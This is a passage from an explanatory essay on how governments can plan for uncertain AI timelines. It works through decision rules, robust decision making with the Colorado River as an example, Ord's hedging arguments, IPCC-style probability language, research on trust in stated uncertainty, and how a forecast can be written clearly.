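The dispute combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether a figure such as 5% is meaningful, and it is, at least as a description of someone's belief. A person who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe considers it about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of twenty. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that unique events can in principle be given probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* describes the economist John Maynard Keynes's view that some probabilities have no numerical value, but even then a person can often judge which of two outcomes is more likely.

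Nobody can show that any published estimate of extinction risk from AI is accurate. This is as much of a problem for someone who relies on an estimate of 0.01% as for someone who relies on one of 20%.

The third question is whether a state may act on the figure, and the answer depends on what it wants to do. In Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out precaution. They ask for a stronger justification the more a measure has these features:

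- It restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm.
- It burdens people who would not directly cause the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of making laws.

An emergency order against open models would have all three, while an ordinary law requiring companies to report accidents would have few or none. A legislature could reasonably pass the reporting law without deciding whether the risk is 1% or 20%. *Radical Optionality* makes a similar case for building up governments' capacity to oversee AI, arguing that transformative AI might arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what risks it will bring, and that the necessary institutions take years to build. This argument doesn't depend on an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, though it does rely on a probability expressed in words, "a real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years.

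Even an accurate probability would not be enough to justify the emergency order. If everyone agreed that the risk was 5%, the government would still have to show that banning open models would reduce it, and that the people who use and publish those models should bear the burden.

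## How can one decide when the probabilities are disputed?

A government that can't agree on the chance of early transformative AI still has to choose a plan, even if the plan is to do nothing. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices. Some need no probabilities, but different rules can lead to different plans.

### Three rules and one table

Suppose a government has three plans. The early plan assumes that AI will arrive within about five years, and spends heavily on safety rules and emergency preparations now. The late plan leaves most of this work for later. The staged plan starts with cheap preparations and expands them if warning signs appear. The table gives invented losses for each plan, which combine its cost with the harm it fails to prevent:

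| Plan | Loss if AI arrives early | Loss if AI arrives late | Worst loss | Largest regret | Expected loss if early arrival is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | 30 | **30** | 20 | 28 |
| Late | 100 | 10 | 100 | 80 | 28 |
| Staged | 35 | 15 | 35 | **15** | **19** |

A plan's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best plan available for that future. If AI arrives early, the staged plan loses 35 and the best plan loses 20, so the staged plan's regret is 15. If AI arrives late, the best plan loses 10 and the staged plan's regret is 5.

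One rule, associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, is to choose the plan whose worst loss is smallest. Here that is the early plan, which never loses more than 30. Because the rule uses only worst cases, the choice would be the same even if AI had a one-in-a-million chance of arriving early, although the staged plan loses half as much when AI arrives late.

If the government minimises its largest regret, a rule associated with Leonard Savage, it chooses the staged plan. But under this rule, the choice can depend on plans that nobody adopts. Suppose an adviser proposes a crash programme that loses 10 if AI arrives early and 60 if it arrives late. The government rejects the programme because its largest regret is 50. However, adding the programme lowers the smallest possible loss from early arrival from 20 to 10, which raises the staged plan's largest regret to 25. The early plan's largest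 regret is still 20, so the government switches to the early plan.

Minimising the expected loss has neither problem, but it requires a probability.

### A range that gives the same answer

If *p* is the probability of early arrival, the expected losses are:

- **Early plan:** 20*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 − 10*p*
- **Late plan:** 100*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 90*p*
- **Staged plan:** 35*p* + 15(1 − *p*) = 15 + 20*p*

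The staged plan beats the late plan when *p* is above 1/14, or about 7%, and beats the early plan when *p* is below 50%. An official who puts *p* at 10% and one who puts it at 45% can therefore agree on the staged plan without settling their disagreement. They only have to agree that *p* is between 7% and 50%, which is much easier to defend than a single figure such as 23%. Forecasters can also use this range to see which disputes matter. New evidence changes the choice of plan only if it moves *p* past one of the two thresholds, as a shift from 45% to 55% would and a shift from 20% to 30% would not.

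Some forecasters' estimates fall outside this range. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so he would choose the staged plan. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top experts is less than five years away, so he would choose the early plan. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel may well put the chance below 7% and prefer the late plan.

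But the staged plan is a tolerable compromise even for people whose probabilities fall outside the range. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a loss of 29 from the staged plan, 23 from the early plan and 73 from the late plan. Someone who believes it is 3% expects a loss of about 16 from the staged plan and 13 from the late plan.

The range depends on the losses, which people may dispute as much as the probabilities. If the staged plan lost 60 instead of 35 when AI arrived early, it would be the best plan only for probabilities between 11% and 27%.

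### Robust decision making, step by step

A real policy has more than two possible futures, and nobody knows offhand what it would lose in each. Robust decision making is a method for comparing plans in thousands of simulated futures. It grew out of arguments at RAND in the 1980s about computer models of war. When a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the models' supporters to predict how the conflict would go. The supporters declined, saying that the models provided insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

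Robust decision making gives a partial answer, which is that a model can show where a plan would fail even if it can't show what will happen. The analysis has five steps:

1. **List the plans.** The people involved also list their goals and the things they are uncertain about, and analysts choose a model that connects them.
2. **Simulate many futures.** Each future is one combination of values for the uncertain inputs. Analysts run every plan in every future.
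3. **Find where each plan fails.** An algorithm searches the results for a simple condition that separates failures from successes, such as "progress is fast and fewer than three countries cooperate".
4. **Revise the plans.** Analysts add measures that deal with the failures, then test the new plans in the same futures and in harder ones.
5. **Set triggers.** The plan names the signs to watch, the level at which to act and what to do then.

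This method identifies the inputs that change the decision, which may differ from those that sensitivity analysis identifies as changing the forecast the most. Whether AI arrives in 2050 or 2090 greatly affects the spread of a forecast, but probably has very little effect on what a government should do next year.

An early RAND study applied this method to climate policy. The researchers used a model with 30 uncertain inputs to compare carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither. They tested the policies in 1,611 futures that all matched the history of 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in their emissions by the middle of the century. Taxes alone did best if new technology spread easily and climate change did little damage. Otherwise, taxes and subsidies together did best. The researchers then had a computer search for futures that contradicted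 this conclusion. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that advice based on predictions can undermine trust when surprises are certain, and that it makes it easy for opponents of a policy to attack the prediction without discussing whether the policy is good.

### The Colorado River

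Water planners have used the method most extensively. The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people, and climate change could reduce its flow by an unknown amount. In a study completed in 2012, the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states simulated the river in 23,508 futures up to 2060. One of their goals was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet.

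The existing rules were likely to fail if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is the amount of water that covers an acre of land one foot deep.) These two conditions are much more useful to a planner than a disputed probability of drought, because she can watch for them.

The planners then tested plans with triggers. Each simulated year, a manager checked the levels of the two main reservoirs and the flow over the previous five years. If these fell below set thresholds, the manager started the next project on a list, such as a desalination plant or a water recycling scheme. In follow-up work, Evan Bloom compared such plans with two fixed ones. The plan to change nothing did badly in dry futures, and the plan to build everything wasted money in wet ones. The plans with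 triggers did reasonably well in both, though some still built too little in the driest futures.

The method is now part of official planning. In January 2026 the Bureau of Reclamation published a draft analysis of five options to replace the river's operating rules, which expire at the end of the year. The bureau argues that scientists have no agreed way to say how likely each pattern of flow is, so it compares how well the options perform across many patterns. Native News Online reported beforehand that the draft would not name a preferred option, and the seven states had still not agreed on how to share the cuts. Simulations can show how large those cuts may have to be, but the states still have to settle who should take them.

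### What has been done for AI?

In their April 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues apply the same ideas to AI. They recommend treating forecasts the way defence planners treat a war over Taiwan, as a possibility that needs a plan even if it is unlikely. Some investments should be worthwhile whenever AI arrives, such as government experts who understand AI, independent tests of new systems, and forums for international coordination. For other policies, they match the timing to the kind of evidence:

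| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Security and safety measures | When a system shows a dangerous capability, even if it has not been released |
| Research, talent and computing infrastructure | Continuously, whatever the forecasts |
| Help for workers who lose their jobs | When the effects appear, using programmes set up in advance |

They also want governments to decide in advance what developments would make them revise plans that assume transformative AI will arrive late. One example is AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without help. Another is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Most of their other recommendations aim to improve the evidence, including through independent checks of influential forecasting models and monitoring that is faster than an annual review.

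Sarma and colleagues object to the common argument that governments should prepare for early AI because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. They say this argument can justify almost any precaution, and that the harm from excessive regulation is easy to miss because nobody can count the inventions that were never made. They instead look for actions that help in every scenario. But they use the same argument for security policy, where they tell governments to assume the shorter plausible timelines because being caught unprepared would be so harmful.

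None of this comes from a simulation. Sarma and colleagues recommend strategies without testing them in a set of futures. Nobody seems to have published a full robust decision analysis of plans for transformative AI. Other proposals outline a model in which AI developers, users and regulators interact, without running it.

A simulation could change the recommendations. For example, continuous support for AI research looks robust if the main danger is falling behind other countries, but it might make things worse if AI arrives early and is hard to control. Simulating both futures would quickly reveal this conflict, though the analyst would still need a believable model of how research funding affects the risk.

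### Hedging and long-term projects

Ord warns officials against treating a wide range of dates as permission to pick the one they like. He compares such officials to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because experts also consider it credible that the volcano won't erupt. He recommends that governments, universities and civil society hedge more against early AI by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. In the interview with Wiblin, he added that they should also build institutions and negotiate treaties that may take many years.

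Ord gives different advice to people who already work on AI safety. He suspects that many of them have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival, so they neglect projects that take five years or more. A book, for example, takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. It is still a better choice than a quick project if, when finished in time, it would be worth more than 1.25 times as much. Ord also points to Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he could never have matched their donations on his own.

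Ord acknowledges that the calculation leaves out one advantage of quick projects. Few people work on AI safety now compared with the number who probably will later, so an extra person may achieve more today. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

One reader of Ord's essay agreed that forecasts should be broad but argued that most people should still focus on early arrival. The reader gave full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years, which would halve the value of Ord's book. The reader added that people know more about the world in which early AI would arrive, and that early arrival is probably more dangerous, so good work could prevent more harm. Finally, the reader expected work aimed at early AI to remain useful if AI comes late, but thought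 work aimed at late AI was less likely to help if AI comes early.

This last argument is about one number in the table, the early plan's loss of 30 if AI arrives late. If early work transfers well enough to reduce that loss to 17, the early plan becomes the best choice whenever early arrival is more than 12% likely, instead of 50%. Ord and his critic could therefore agree that early arrival is 20% likely and still choose different plans, because they disagree about the size of this loss.

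Some kinds of work probably transfer between timelines better than others. A good method for testing whether an AI system is deceptive should be useful in 2028 or 2040. Political work may transfer badly, because by 2035 other people will probably be in power and other companies may lead the industry. Campaigners who predict disaster by 2028 could also lose credibility if it doesn't happen. Another commenter pointed out that AI companies have used the possibility of early AI to justify racing for the lead, which could do harm on any timeline.

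Researchers can hedge as a community instead of individually. Someone who is good at urgent technical work can specialise in it while someone else starts a PhD, as long as funders make sure that their combined work covers both short and long timelines.

### Do the chosen futures hide probabilities?

Analysts who use robust decision making to avoid relying on disputed probabilities often score a plan by the share of futures in which it does acceptably. Suppose a plan passes when its regret is 10 or less. In the table, the early plan passes only if AI arrives early, and the other two pass only if it arrives late. If an analyst simulates three early futures and seven late ones, the early plan passes in 30% of them and the others in 70%. If she simulates seven early and three late, the scores are reversed. Her mix of futures therefore weights early and late arrival as probabilities would, even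 though she never stated any.

This problem arose in the Colorado River draft. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains how staff selected 400 possible sequences of river flow. They first removed 996 very wet sequences from one set of 5,600, because they considered the high flows dubious and didn't want them to make the final selection wetter. They then used an algorithm that picks sequences as different as possible from those already chosen, which gives unusual patterns more weight than they had in the original set.

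These are reasonable choices, but excluding some futures as too dubious is a judgement about their probability, and other people would have judged differently. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* reports complaints that the draft's flow estimates don't allow for the scarcity that climate change will bring.

The objection is strongest when an analyst reports only a score, such as "the plan succeeds in 70% of futures", which readers can mistake for a 70% chance of success. The objection is weaker when she reports the conditions under which each plan fails, because adding more futures of the same kind doesn't change those conditions. She can also state the probabilities openly and show where the decision changes, as with the range from 7% to 50%. Neither method accounts for a future that nobody thought to include.

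### When robust plans are costly or weak

A plan that works in every future may be too expensive. Building every project on the Colorado list would protect the water supply in more futures than any other plan tested, but much of the money would be wasted if the river recovered. A robust plan for AI could similarly grow into a long list of precautions, each useful in some future.

A compromise can also be too weak to do much good, because a government that spends half of what an emergency requires may get very little for its money. Suppose the staged plan lost 70 if AI arrived early and 25 if it arrived late. Both losses would still fall between those of the other two plans, but the staged plan would not be the best choice at any probability. When early arrival is 20% likely, for example, it would lose 34 on average, and each of the others would lose 28.

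Sometimes every available plan is too weak. Bloom found that if the chance of a severe decline in the river's flow was about 30% or more, the projects on the list would probably not be enough, and the region would need larger changes, such as new ways of pricing water. The measures that Sarma and colleagues consider robust mostly help a government notice what AI can do, but don't provide a way to control a dangerous system. They accept that many of these measures would not be ready in time if AI arrived within a few years, and recommend starting immediately with whatever can be done quickly.

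### Triggers that fire too late

The staged plan's loss from early arrival is 35 only if the warning signs appear in time and the government acts on them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it acts too late and loses 100, as it would have with the late plan. The staged plan's average loss from early arrival then rises to 48 and its regret to 28, so minimising regret favours the early plan. An 8% chance of acting too late is enough to change the choice.

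Whether a trigger gives enough warning depends on how quickly AI improves. One of Sarma and colleagues' example triggers is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks. If that means 80 hours of work, and the government must be ready before AI can do 2,000-hour projects, AI's time horizon would have to double 4.6 times between the trigger and that deadline. This would take 20 months if the horizon doubles every 131 days, and less than 14 months if it doubles every 89 days. Sarma and colleagues think that setting up retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance takes years, so the government would have to start well before the trigger. Planners might also fail to notice when AI reaches the 80-hour level, because METR's measurements are unreliable for horizons that long.

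Even decades of good data may leave a planner unsure. In one of Bloom's simulations, a river was in severe decline, and in 2012 the water manager gave that a 25% probability. By 2040 she knew the river was declining but was still not certain that the decline was severe.

A lower threshold gives more warning but also more false alarms, and officials may stop responding after a few of those. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers, but they also warn against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response, because policy has changed little even though AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable. They would instead use the signs to structure regular reviews.

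A review is more flexible than an automatic rule, but it takes time and gives opponents another chance to delay. For a threat that leaves 14 months to respond, a sensible compromise would be for a legislature to approve the money and powers in advance and require a quick vote once the trigger is met. The legislature could take cheap but slow steps, such as hiring experts, without waiting for a trigger.

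### What is better information worth?

If a government knew when AI would arrive before choosing a plan, it would choose the early or late plan to match. With a 20% chance of early arrival, its expected loss would be 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12. Without this knowledge, its best choice is the staged plan, which has an expected loss of 19. Perfect information is therefore worth 19 − 12 = 7 units, and the government should pay no more than that for a forecast.

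Real forecasts are worth less. Suppose a forecaster predicts "early" or "late" and is equally accurate in both cases:

| Accuracy | Expected loss | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 19.0 | 0 |
| 80% | 18.4 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 15.2 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 12.0 | 7.0 |

A 70% accurate forecast is worth nothing to this government because it would not change the decision. A prediction of "early" raises the chance of early arrival from 20% to 37%, and a prediction of "late" lowers it to 10%, but the staged plan is best at both probabilities. Since nobody can show that long-range AI forecasts are even 70% accurate, a slightly better prediction of the date may not be worth much.

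Sarma and colleagues argue that better forecasting is still valuable because it helps governments decide what to watch and when to reconsider. Information about the plans can be valuable too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the staged plan would fail completely in an emergency and lose 100. Its expected loss is then 25.5, which is still lower than the other plans' 28. A government could run an exercise this year to test the plan. If the exercise could reveal beforehand whether the plan would work, the government could switch plans when it wouldn't, reducing its expected loss by 2 units to 23.5.

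Information also has to arrive in time. If waiting for a perfect forecast would add more than 35 units to the loss from early arrival, waiting adds more than 0.2 × 35 = 7 units to the expected loss, and the government should act without the forecast. Ord thinks the uncertainty about timelines is very unlikely to go away until transformative AI is almost here, when only the crudest responses will still be possible.

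## How should an uncertain forecast be stated?

A government can prepare sensibly for an uncertain date only if it understands how uncertain the forecaster is. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will be able to do almost any remote job by the end of 2030, a 45% chance by the end of 2035 and a 70% chance by the end of 2045. Her median is 2037, and her 80% interval runs from 2028 to 2075. These numbers are invented. She could report her belief in any of these formats:

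| Format | Example | What readers learn | What they can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single year | "2037" | A date they can remember | How uncertain she is, and whether 2037 is her median or her most likely year |
| Interval | "80% likely to be between 2028 and 2075" | How uncertain she is | Whether early or late dates in the range are more likely |
| Full distribution | A curve | The chance of arrival by every date | Which details come from evidence and which from the formula for the curve |
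| Probabilities by several dates | "20% by 2030, 45% by 2035, 70% by 2045" | The chances of early and late arrival | How the chances change between those dates |
| Scenarios without probabilities | Stories of fast and slow progress | How events could unfold | How likely each story is |
| Verbal scale | "Unlikely by 2030" | That she thinks the chance is below one half | Whether she means 30% or 0.1% |

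A forecast is probably most useful to planners when it gives the probability of arrival by each of several dates. In the earlier example of three government plans, the staged plan was best if the chance of early arrival was between 7% and 50%. An official can choose a plan straight away from a forecast of "20% by 2030", but not from one that gives only the date 2037.

### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

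A single year is easy to quote, but readers can easily misread it. Ord observes that academics may hope people will take a named year as the median, but most people take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. If Kokotajlo summed up his forecast as "four years", almost everyone would think he meant three to five, but his 80% interval ran from about one year to 25.

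*AI 2027* was meant to illustrate one important way that events could go, and its authors had broad forecasts with medians later than 2027. According to Ord, many media outlets nevertheless reported it as a sharp prediction. He expects some people to dismiss the authors, and perhaps everyone who worries about AI, if 2027 passes without incident. He doesn't cite a survey of readers, but the newspaper stories about Kokotajlo postponing his date suggest that Ord is right.

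By Kokotajlo's own August estimate, there was a 77% chance that 2027 would end without AI that matches top experts, which would make the scenario look like a failed prediction. Leaving the year out of the title would have reduced this risk, but fewer people might have read the scenario.

### How people read probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives probability words fixed meanings. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand these words. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the panel's authors had in mind.

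Some volunteers had no guide to the words, and others could open the panel's table of definitions whenever they liked. The rest saw a numerical range beside each phrase, such as "very likely (greater than 90%)". Here are the median answers:

| Phrase | Panel's meaning | Without a range in the sentence | With a range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
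| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the ranges, the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Adding the ranges reduced the share of answers outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%.

Budescu and other colleagues later repeated the experiment in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that people in all 25 samples gave answers closer to 50% than the panel intended. Putting ranges in the sentences roughly doubled the share of correct answers for the extreme terms, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely", but most answers were still wrong. Budescu told the news site SciDev.Net (Verma, Howgego and Padma) that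 some participants' views about the climate may have influenced their answers. Strong views about AI could easily influence how people read AI forecasts in the same way.

Describing an event vaguely may make the problem worse. In the 2009 experiment, readers took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a specific rise in sea level. This is weak evidence because the sentences also differed in other ways, but it is another reason to define the threshold before giving the odds.

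The panel's scale is also too coarse for disputes about AI risk. "Unlikely" covers 0 to 33%. The sceptics gave a 0.12% chance of an AI catastrophe and the concerned experts gave 20%, so both groups could have called it unlikely.

### Why the climate panel separates likelihood from confidence

Two people can give the same probability from very different evidence. Suppose one doctor has given a drug to 10,000 patients and another has given it to four, and half of each doctor's patients recovered. Both doctors might give the next patient a 50% chance of recovery. If that patient recovers, the first doctor's success rate stays at about 50%, while the second doctor's rises to 60%.

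The climate panel therefore has a separate scale for confidence. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tell report authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Report authors then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence describes how well supported a finding is, and readers should not treat it as a probability.

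Authors should normally have high confidence in a finding before they state its likelihood. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two ratings without a probability. They also must not use "about as likely as not", which means 33% to 66%, to mean that they don't know.

Under these rules, a forecaster would probably not give a probability for transformative AI. This would stop readers from mistaking her judgement for a measurement, but an official who needs to know whether the chance is above 7% would have to make up a number. It seems better to give the probability and write "limited evidence, low agreement" next to it. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes how the panel has increasingly used ideas from research on deep uncertainty to include findings that matter for policy but in which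 scientists have less confidence.

Two other recommendations from the panel would suit AI forecasters. Each member of a group should write down an estimate before the group discusses it, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Authors should also consider stating both the chance that an event will happen and the chance that it won't, since people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving.

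### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Forecasters may worry that readers will stop trusting them if they admit how much they don't know. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, studied this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. For example, some read only that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. Others also saw a range, 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others a sentence explaining that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust from 1 to 7:

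| | Number alone | Number and range | Number and vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The small fall in trust among people who saw the range could have been due to chance. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had no clear effect on trust in the source. In an experiment about immigration, people's existing attitudes to immigration didn't change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

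van der Bles and colleagues then ran a test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Some saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range considered the figure less certain but didn't trust it, or the statisticians, measurably less. The word "estimated" alone had no clear effect, so a forecaster who adds it to a date has probably not told her readers anything. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, got similar results with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. A range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

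These results are encouraging, but they concern facts about the present, and the unemployment range in the first experiment extended only 5% either side of the estimate. People might react differently to a forecast of 2028 to 2075. Some earlier studies were also less encouraging. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes one on environmental health in which about a third of participants thought that discussing a range made the government seem less competent. Van der Bles and colleagues never found that admitting uncertainty increased trust. Forecasters should give ranges because readers need them, but shouldn't expect to seem more trustworthy for doing so.

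### The International AI Safety Report

The closest equivalent to the climate panel's reports for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They write that by 2030 it is "plausible" that progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. To make this more concrete, they include four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries:

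| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that still can't learn new skills well | Antibiotics, which became harder to discover after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that does many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's Law |
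| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

The scenarios help officials imagine what they might have to prepare for, and people who disagree about the odds can all use them. But Bengio and colleagues give no probabilities, and "plausible" has no fixed meaning. One reader might give the last scenario a 5% chance, while another might give it 25% because there are four.

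This format also makes it hard to show how new evidence has changed the forecast. In the first scenario, progress hits fundamental limits after 2025. AI improved so much in 2026 that a stall beginning in January of that year is no longer credible, though a later stall still is. If the report had given probabilities, its next edition could show how far the chance of a stall had fallen and which other scenarios had become more likely.

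Bengio and colleagues do give numbers where they have better data. For example, they write that studies suggest AI algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, but that the rate could be anywhere from two to six times. Over four years, that range compounds to an improvement of between 16-fold and roughly 1,300-fold. A planner who saw only the central figure would expect an 81-fold improvement and not know how wrong that might be.

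### A model statement

The forecaster from the start of this section could state her belief like this. All the figures are illustrative.

> This forecast concerns the first AI system that can do 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2026, at least as well as the people who held them and at no greater cost. An independent panel would test the system on a random sample of 200 of those jobs. If no law, treaty or agreement between companies halts large training runs for more than six months, there is about a 20% chance that such a system will exist by the end of 2030, a 45% chance by the end of 2035 and a 70% chance by the end of 2045. A two-year worldwide halt starting before 2033 would reduce the 45% to about 35%. The 2035 figure depends most on two assumptions. It is about 65% if the skills AI learns on tasks that computers can check carry over to messier work, and 30% if they don't.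 It is about 55% if AI greatly speeds up AI research, and 35% if it doesn't. If both assumptions are true, it is about 70%, and if both are false, about 15%. The forecast also allows a 30% chance that the forecasting model is unsound. The 2035 figure is about 60% if the model is sound and 15% if it isn't. The evidence is limited and agreement among experts is low. By the end of 2027, a trial will test AI on month-long projects in ordinary companies. If AI completes at least half of them, which is about 40% likely, the 45% should rise to about 55%. Otherwise it should fall to about 40%.

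Readers can check most of these numbers against each other. The forecasting model's 60% and the 15% fallback combine to 46.5%, as in the earlier example of an unsound model. The forecaster rounds this to 45% because her evidence can't distinguish between the two. The estimates she would hold after each possible trial result, weighted by the chance of that result, also average close to her present estimate, since 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 40% = 46%. If she expected to raise her estimate whatever the trial found, she should raise it now.

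Readers can see from the two assumptions where they disagree with her. Someone who is sure that AI's skills won't carry over to messy work can use 30% instead of 45% without rejecting the rest of the forecast. She also gives the combined results because changing one assumption at a time would have produced a range of only 30% to 65%.

Journalists will probably quote one sentence at most, so the forecaster should write one that includes both the condition and the odds: "Unless there is a long halt to AI development, there is about a 20% chance that AI will be able to do almost any remote job by the end of 2030, and a 45% chance by the end of 2035."

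From the same evidence, someone else might write, "AI will be able to do almost any remote job in March 2037." This is falsely precise because it turns her median into a prediction, although she gives that month only about a 0.2% chance. It also omits the condition about a halt, so a reader can't tell whether the date allows for one.

The forecaster's uncertainty doesn't justify delaying preparation, because it includes a 20% chance that AI will be able to do remote work by the end of 2030. A dismissive statement of the forecast, such as "Nobody can predict when AI will be able to do remote work, so governments don't need to plan for it yet," leaves out that chance. Its first half is fairly reasonable. Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" undersells what forecasters know but still summarizes a broad forecast much better than a single year does. A minister who believed the falsely precise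 statement might put off preparing until the mid-2030s, and one who believed the dismissive statement might put it off indefinitely, so neither would be ready if AI could do remote work by 2030.
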